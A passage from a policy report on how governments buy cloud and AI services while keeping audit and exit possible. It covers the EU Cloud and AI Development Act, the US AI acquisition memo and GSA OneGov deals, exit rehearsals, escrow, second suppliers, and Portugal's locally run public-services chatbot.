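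Irion estimates that about 70% of public activities would fall under level 1, and warns that the framework could become a ceiling on what public bodies may demand. American hyperscalers could still qualify for level 2. She wants governments to use several suppliers by default, while the bill only asks them to consider doing so.

The bill is not yet law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. Parliament has a draft report but must still agree on a text with the member states' governments. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* describes the telecoms industry's concern about extending the duties to private operators of critical services. If the law entered into force in July 2027, the first risk assessments would be due by July 2028, and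 some of the moves they required could take until mid-2029.

### Cost, trade and capability

Sovereign products cost more to build and run. According to an analysis published by The Republic of Agora (2025), sovereign clouds are no more secure technically than ordinary ones and make the countries that use them less competitive. The analysis cites a think tank's estimate that sovereignty rules in an earlier EU certification scheme would have led to annual losses of €29 billion to €610 billion. That range is too wide to help much in deciding whether the new bill is worth its cost. According to the same analysis, however, sovereign clouds give governments more "visibility, access, and political control". Auditors need visibility and access, even if the encryption is no better.

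Audits could also hurt the European firms that the bill is meant to help. Suppose an audit costs €500,000. A provider with €10 million of public sales would spend 5% of that revenue on the audit, while a hyperscaler with €1 billion would spend 0.05%. The automatic recognition for smaller firms applies only to level 1. Connect Europe (2026), the association of European telecoms companies, which stand to gain from the bill, supports it but wants "ambitious but proportionate" requirements.

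American suppliers object that the bill discriminates against them. CCIA, the industry association that supported Anthropic in court, made this argument on the day the bill appeared (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). The Commission can reply that foreign companies may compete for everything at levels 1 and 2, and that it can approve countries for level 3. A country would qualify only if, among other things, it could not force its companies to disrupt a service or apply sanctions that EU law does not recognise. American companies would probably fail that test under current law. Irion still worries that the Commission, which would decide, could give in to geopolitical pressure, and wants it to consult the public and publish its reasons.

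Public buyers would also have to give European suppliers a small bonus for contributions to Europe's technology industry, including chips designed or made there. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120. The bonus could help a European bidder win a close contest but could not make up for a much worse product.

The most difficult objection to sovereign AI is that the strongest models are American, so a department that excludes them may get worse results. A department could instead use American models for ordinary work and keep an open-weight model on its own machines for sensitive tasks or emergencies. This costs more than using one supplier, and staff would have to practise with the weaker model to be able to fall back on it. The difference in capability matters much less for a payroll system or an archive, so a department gives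 up less by choosing sovereign infrastructure for those.

### Would a national champion be easier to audit?

A national champion is a domestic company that the state supports as a matter of policy. Inspectors would have some advantages in auditing one, because they could rely on domestic courts and would not need another government's consent to see evidence. If the state owned the company, ministers could also appoint directors and order it to keep better logs. Public employees also have less reason than contractors to cut quality, as in the model by Hart and colleagues.

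But a state that owns a supplier also loses money and prestige when an auditor finds a serious fault. The ministry that bought the system, the ministry that owns the company and the politicians who promoted it would all prefer a favorable audit, so the problem of reluctant officials extends beyond the purchasing department to much of the government. The company may also be the only domestic firm in its field, which would leave the state with no alternative it considered acceptable. Meinhardt and colleagues found that governments back many of the most mature sovereign AI companies and sometimes select a particular firm to build national capacity. They did not study whether those governments audit their chosen firms less strictly.

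State ownership did not make faults easier to expose at the British Post Office. For years the Post Office denied that its Horizon accounting system was faulty while prosecuting hundreds of branch managers using evidence from Horizon. The state was the only shareholder, but ministers left the matter to the company's management. The parallel with a national champion is imperfect because the Post Office used Horizon, while a private company, Fujitsu, supplied it.

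The EU bill would give the main supervisory role to the country where a cloud provider has its head office, so a French authority would supervise a French champion. As a check on favouritism, authorities in other member states would have 60 days to object before a service was approved, and the Commission could make the final decision. Irion would prefer to give the Commission's coordinating role to an independent board of national authorities, because she questions how independent the Commission would be as an overseer and how much power the bill gives it.

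That check would not apply to supercomputers, because the bill covers cloud services. France sits on the board of EuroHPC JU, which buys machines from Bull, so if the French state owned Bull, it would be both the seller's owner and a member of the buyer's board. Excluding France from decisions about Bull would deal with the most obvious conflict. But the other governments would still know that rejecting Bull, or publishing a damaging report about it, could leave Europe with HPE as its only established integrator.

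## Which purchasing rules keep audit and exit possible, and what do they cost?

A government that must use foreign suppliers can still sign contracts that make those suppliers easier to inspect and to leave. Buyers have seven main tools, which remove different barriers.

| Tool | Barrier it removes | Who must enforce it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and log-access clauses | The supplier holds the evidence | The department, and auditors it does not control | Staff who can interpret the evidence |
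| Tested exit plan | Nobody knows what leaving would take | The department; an audit office can check that the test happened | Staff time for each rehearsal |
| Portability requirements | Data and models work with only one supplier | The department, before it pays | Giving up some of the supplier's special features |
| Open interfaces between modules | Replacing one part means replacing the rest | The technical team that approves the design | Extra design and testing |
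| Code escrow | The supplier closes or ends support | The department and the agent that holds the code | Fees, and trials of the deposited copy |
| Split awards | No second supplier is ready | The department and whoever funds it | Smaller discounts, and staff trained on two systems |
| Publicly run fallback | Every supplier can refuse or withdraw | The public body that runs it | Machines and scarce specialists |

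### The American rules for buying AI

In April 2025 the director of the US budget office issued purchasing rules for AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The rules require contracts that let an agency test a system regularly, for example every quarter. The agency must use its own test data, which should resemble the real work and be hidden from the supplier, who could otherwise prepare the system for the test.

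Contracts must also protect the agency against lock-in. The protections may include training for whoever takes over the work, portable data and models, and rights to code written under the contract. When comparing bids, agencies can favour companies that neither demand a minimum spend nor give discounts for exclusivity. The rules have applied since the end of September 2025 to new tenders and to extensions of older contracts.

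The memo leaves several gaps. It exempts national security systems and intelligence agencies, as well as AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. An agency may let the supplier run the tests, provided the agency monitors them closely. Contracts must let officials share test results within the agency but could still restrict sharing outside it. The memo sets no penalty for an agency that leaves the terms out, so enforcement depends mostly on the purchasing departments.

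The memo's rules do not apply to the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, studied that agreement and concludes that the government's failure to secure audit rights and transparency matters more than the argument over "any lawful use" (Tillipman, 2026). OpenAI supplies its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud and keeps control of the safety systems around them. It might therefore restrict the Pentagon more in practice than Anthropic tried to by contract, and officials could find it hard to tell without an audit right.

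Even a good clause works only if someone uses it. The F-35 programme had a contractual right to reports on government property but did not enforce it. There is still little public evidence on how often agencies use the memo's testing right, or what they find.

### AI for a dollar

GSA, the federal purchasing agency, negotiates government-wide prices through its OneGov programme. In August 2025 it announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would supply their AI tools to agencies for $1, and Google offered Gemini for $0.47 an agency. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, giving about 3.4 million people access.

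Edwards (2025) criticized the discount deals in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, warning that the government would come to rely on a few companies and that a breach at one of them could expose data from many agencies. Tillipman told a webinar that the deals might not tie agencies to a product technically, but that staff were already locked in by habit because they had built projects and routines around one chatbot and would not want to start again. She also noted that federal purchasing rules warn against below-cost entry prices, because the buyer has less leverage once it depends on the product.

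GSA argues that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase. Its acting purchasing chief, Laura Stanton, also argued that the government wastes bargaining power when agencies buy the same product separately on different terms. GSA puts the savings from OneGov's AI deals at about $1.4 billion for roughly 3.5 million employees, or $400 each, but does not explain the calculation. If it compared the deals with list prices, $400 is also a rough guide to what agencies would have paid per employee without the promotion.

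The discounts were due to end on 30 September 2026, and as late as August GSA had not announced what would follow. Google's reseller said only that customers would have to renew at a price per user. The terms that emerged were better than the critics had feared:

- OpenAI offers 50% off its usage prices for 27 months from October 2026, with no minimum spend.
- Anthropic offers 40% off, also with no minimum, as Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports.
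- Google extended its $0.47 price to 28 February 2027, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

Agencies that use ChatGPT or Claude now pay for their usage instead of a nominal dollar. That price was unlikely to last, so the increase alone is not evidence of hold-up. An agency with no minimum spending commitment can also move its work to another vendor without paying both. Competition probably helped, since the three companies were selling similar products to the same customers.

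Being formally free to change vendors may not be enough to make exit possible, as the case of the Department of Health and Human Services shows. The department gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025, knowing that the price was temporary. In October 2026 it announced that it would award Anthropic a contract without competition and hold a broader competition later (Alder (2026), in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). The purpose was to keep Claude running when the discount ended (Bruce (2026), in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*). The department had ten months to hold the competition first. Its staff may prefer Claude, but without rival bids it is difficult to know how much that preference costs.

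Paying by use also creates a problem for auditors. Wilkinson cites the analyst firm Gartner's warning that suppliers do not make clear how they count and bill tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An agency that cannot check the count cannot verify its bill or compare a rival's price, so its audit right needs to cover how the supplier counts tokens.

It is also unclear who should use such a right, because GSA signs the general agreement and each agency places its own orders. Officials told FedScoop that this creates confusion about who holds the companies to account. Through OneGov, GSA (2025) also offered Claude to two overseers, Congress and the courts, for the same nominal fee, subject to their approval. A congressional committee could then be questioning a company whose nearly free product its own staff use every day.

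### Rehearsing an exit

A written exit plan can contain errors that nobody notices until the department needs it. To test the plan, officials could load a copy of recent records into a second supplier's system, process the same cases on both systems, and record the differences, the hours and the cost. An audit office could then ask when the plan was last tested and what the result was, which is much easier to answer than whether the department could leave.

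Bright, Emeny and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement*, recommend that the Pentagon run migration exercises every quarter, after about 18 months of preparation. They also want review boards that can reject designs that would create too much dependence on a vendor.

Much of the preparation for changing suppliers consists of making data and models portable and using open interfaces. A department can store its data and models in formats that many products read, such as ONNX, an open file format for AI models. It can also put an adapter between its own programs and the supplier's model. If 20 programs send their requests through one adapter, engineers can replace the model by changing the adapter instead of all 20 programs. They still have to test each program, because the new model will answer differently.

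Bright and colleagues give three military examples. In the Pentagon's Global Information Dominance Experiments, software that did not depend on any one vendor combined data from more than 50 sources and was available over 99.5% of the time. The Army spreads its work over AWS, Microsoft and Google. The third example is the Navy's AI programme, and one of the paper's six authors works for the Navy. These examples show that such systems can run, but the paper does not report how long it took to replace a supplier in any of them, or what the extra engineering cost.

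The replacement of Claude is better evidence because the Pentagon actually changed supplier. Security approval and retraining took months, and an open interface does little to shorten either. Having some staff regularly use a second, already approved model would reduce both delays.

Bright and colleagues also want the government to receive the source code and weights of any model trained on government data. A company hired to build a small specialised model might agree, but a leading developer is unlikely to hand over the weights of its main product just because a ministry has adapted a copy. The ministry should therefore at least keep the adaptation data and its own test questions, so that it could repeat the work on another model.

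### Code held by a third party

Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits its source code with an independent agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. For an AI model, the deposit would need to include the weights, the software that runs them, the filters, and the standing instructions. The supplier would have to replace all of this with each new version.

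Public evidence that escrow has kept a government AI system running is hard to find. Escrow suits contracts with small suppliers of specialised products, because such suppliers could realistically fail. It helps less when a department uses a hyperscaler's cloud, because the department could not run the whole cloud even if it had the code. It helps even less with accelerators, because a chip accepts only firmware that its maker has signed. The source code is therefore of little use without the signing key, which no chip maker could prudently deposit.

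A department also needs to test the deposited copy on its own machines. Otherwise, it may not discover that a file is missing until the engineers who could supply it have left. The Pentagon's arrangement for Claude was stronger than escrow because it had a working copy on its own classified systems that Anthropic could not switch off.

### Paying to keep a second supplier

Competition has worked best for governments when the second supplier already had part of the order, as General Electric did in the fighter-engine contest. The Energy Department's rule requiring different architectures likewise protected the department when one design was late.

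Bright and colleagues report that Defense Secretary Hegseth set out a broader Pentagon policy in November 2025, saying that contractors must "maintain at least two qualified sources for critical program content". Because the duty falls on the contractor, Palantir could satisfy it by offering two AI models inside its Maven system, and the Pentagon would remain just as dependent on Palantir.

Some services are hard to split between suppliers. Lockwood objects in *A critique of the call for public AI* that nobody can have two suppliers of email at once. An organisation could divide its staff between two services, but each person would still depend on one. For email, a tested exit plan is probably more useful than splitting the contract.

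A second platform can be expensive. The department in the earlier example spends £100 million a year with its current supplier. A rival would charge £90 million, but moving would cost £60 million. Suppose the department keeps a second platform ready by copying its data there, training some staff and running a few services on it, and that this costs £5 million a year but reduces the cost of moving to £20 million.

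| Over four years | No second platform | Second platform ready |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's charges | £360m | £360m |
| Cost of moving | £60m | £20m |
| Total cost of leaving | £420m | £380m |
| Cost of staying ready | None | £20m |

The total cost of leaving limits what the current supplier can charge. The second platform costs £20 million and lowers that limit by £40 million, so it saves money only if the department uses it to negotiate a price cut of more than £20 million.

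This test is demanding. The department was paying £400 million over the four years, £20 million below the old limit. If it negotiates the price down to £380 million and gets nothing else, it only breaks even. If it also gets the audit terms that it values at £15 million, it comes out £15 million ahead. The platform would also cut the cost of a forced move by £40 million, which is worth £4 million on average if the chance of such a move is 10% over the four years.

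The supplier must also believe that the department could leave, so a second platform that nobody has tested may cost £20 million and win no concessions. Because a department tends to value audit terms less than the public does, it will often decline to pay for readiness to switch, even when that would be worthwhile for the state as a whole. A finance ministry could correct this by centrally funding second platforms for the most important systems.

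### Britain's bulk purchase

The British government hopes to gain bargaining power by pooling its purchases of cloud services. Two senior officials described its National Cloud Infrastructure Procurement in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026). The scheme could cover contracts worth £10 billion to £40 billion over ten years, and the officials expect it to give the government "a materially stronger position from which to influence supplier behaviour and investment". They have moved its completion date from December 2025 to April 2027 to allow time to award the contracts.

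A buyer spending £1 billion to £4 billion a year can ask for terms that no single department would get. It could require every winning supplier to provide the same logs, inspection rights and exit support, which smaller public bodies would then get without negotiating. This would also address the National Audit Office's complaint that the government does not use its full buying power.

But pooling orders can increase dependence if most of the money goes to one company or if discounts require spending a fixed sum. The effect on oversight will depend on how many companies win, whether the government can change how spending is split between them during the ten years, and how heavily it weights audit and exit terms when scoring bids. Some of the bargaining power may already be gone, because HM Revenue & Customs signed its own ten-year contract with AWS in March 2026. The officials also report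 that more than 5,000 commercial staff have completed digital training, which may help, but the figure doesn't show how well they negotiate.

### Should the state build its own?

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, published in September 2024 by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, argues that the US government should own and operate its own cloud infrastructure, data and models, and regulate private AI companies like public utilities. It argues that a public alternative would protect the government if a contractor withheld a service over a political disagreement. Companies would also offer better prices if they knew the government could do the work itself, the paper argues, and public experts would be better at judging what companies sell. The paper also calls for public employees and independent researchers to build advanced models so that they can test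 the models' safety.

Lockwood, who worked in AI infrastructure, published an angry reply the following month. He argued that Vanderbilt had generalised from defence contracting and ignored decades of partnership between technology companies and the laboratories of the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. Those laboratories provide national computing infrastructure without designing their own chips. Much AI software is open source, so the government can already help develop it. His main objection was that the government would keep losing AI specialists, who can earn far more in industry, unless it offered competitive pay, a clear mission and a better workplace.

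The laboratories' experience supports part of each argument. Their public experts can specify and test very advanced machines that private companies build, and Vanderbilt wants more specialists like the 80 or so who reviewed the CORAL bids. But long partnerships did not stop suppliers from leaving, and by 2023 the laboratories could hardly count on a second bidder.

Lockwood also doubted that a successful technology company would ever withhold an important service from the government for political reasons. Events since then mostly support his view. Anthropic refused to lift two limits on Claude, but it kept supplying the Pentagon and offered to help it move to another provider. Governments caused the clearest interruptions, through American sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor and export controls on Anthropic's models. This gives the US government less reason to maintain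 a fallback but gives other governments more, because they lose the service whether a company or a government orders the cutoff.

On safety research, Lockwood thought it unrealistic for the government to compete with the largest AI companies at building models, and preferred that it cooperate with them. But cooperation leaves the developer in control of access. A public body could partly avoid both problems by owning enough accelerators to test models without trying to train the most advanced ones.

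### Buying, building and adapting

Governments have more options than the Vanderbilt dispute suggests. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways a state can obtain a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The state can pay for each use of a company's model, rent a private copy, adapt an openly released model or train a new one. Each option gives the state more control than the one before it, but costs more and requires more expertise. The paper recommends combining these options, with commercial models for ordinary work and more controlled ones for sensitive tasks.

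Several members of the team helped build the public models of Singapore and Switzerland, which gives them experience and a reason to favour such projects. By their figures, adapting an existing model can take far less computing than training a new one. Switzerland used about 6 million GPU-hours to train the 70-billion-weight version of its Apertus model from scratch. Singapore used about 76,000 GPU-hours, roughly one eightieth as many, to adapt an open model of the same size for its SEA-LION project.

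Singapore trained its first models from scratch, partly because the main open model at the time was not licensed for commercial use. It stopped doing this when better licences appeared, and later chose a smaller model because users in the region could not afford to run a larger one. Neither country requires its public bodies to use the national model.

Building can also fail. Lu and colleagues cite a legal chatbot in New York City, which they count as an in-house build. It cost more than $600,000, and the city shut it down after it gave unreliable advice. They also warn that companies usually replace their models within a year, so a public model needs continuing investment to keep its users. They suggest that an undecided country run small training trials and develop its own test questions. The test questions may be the best value, because a government can use them to check any model it has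 bought or built.

### A locally run chatbot in Portugal

Portugal's government website has a chatbot, supplied by a large technology company, that answers questions about more than 2,300 public services. For *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) built a public fallback that runs entirely on a local machine and compared it with the commercial chatbot.

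The researchers copied about 2,300 pages from the website and divided them into paragraphs. When somebody asks a question, the program first checks whether it concerns public services. It then finds up to three relevant pages and passes them to Gervásio, which writes an answer. Gervásio is a version of Meta's open Llama model that the researchers' group adapted to European Portuguese.

The researchers wrote 146 questions with reference answers. Google's Gemini model then drafted longer, chattier versions of each question, and the researchers chose one and edited it where necessary. They asked both chatbots both sets of questions and had another AI model score the answers from 0 to 5 by how closely they matched the reference answers. They also tested the chatbots on 61 questions that a government chatbot should decline, such as a request to diagnose depression.

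| System | Short questions | Longer versions | Improper questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 70 billion weights, with page search | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| Commercial chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
| Local, 70 billion weights, no page search | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Local, 8 billion weights, with page search | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |

The best local system roughly matched the commercial one. However, the model that scored the answers was the version of Llama from which Gervásio was made, and it may have given higher scores to answers in a style like its own. The differences at the top are small enough for that to matter. The local system also gave no useful answer to 6% of the questions it should have handled, because it wrongly classified them as outside its subject.

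All of this ran on one machine with ten NVIDIA L40 accelerators. With 100 people using the large model at once, 95% of short answers arrived within 30 seconds. With 500 people, 95% arrived within 89 seconds, which is longer than many would wait. The small model was much faster but scored far worse. Branco and colleagues call the system affordable but don't give a price for the machine, the electricity or the staff, so a ministry would have to work out the cost itself. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a public body can keep a working alternative on its own premises for a narrow task with a fixed set of documents.

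### What open weights leave unsolved

A department that holds a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it if the developer changes its prices, shuts down or falls under sanctions. The copy does not change without warning, and auditors can test it privately. The department can also hire a different company to run it.

The auditor still cannot see everything. Lu and colleagues point out that most models described as open source are really open-weight, so outsiders may not know what data went into them. The department also becomes responsible for safeguards, logs and security updates that a commercial supplier would normally provide, and needs staff who can manage them. If the developer stops releasing new versions, the fallback slowly becomes outdated.

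Purchasing rules can also rule out this option by accident. When GSA revised its AI clause in the summer of 2026, Palantir, Microsoft and NVIDIA were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause relaxed some of the rules for fully open models.

Open weights don't reduce dependence on hardware suppliers. Portugal's local chatbot needs NVIDIA accelerators, and Switzerland trained Apertus on a supercomputer with about 11,000 NVIDIA chips. AMD has its own software for running AI models, so a department could move an open model to AMD's chips after some adaptation and testing. It would then depend on AMD for firmware and on an integrator for repairs. A fallback machine will keep working for years after a supplier withdraws, long enough to arrange a replacement,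 but the replacement will probably have to come from the same few companies.
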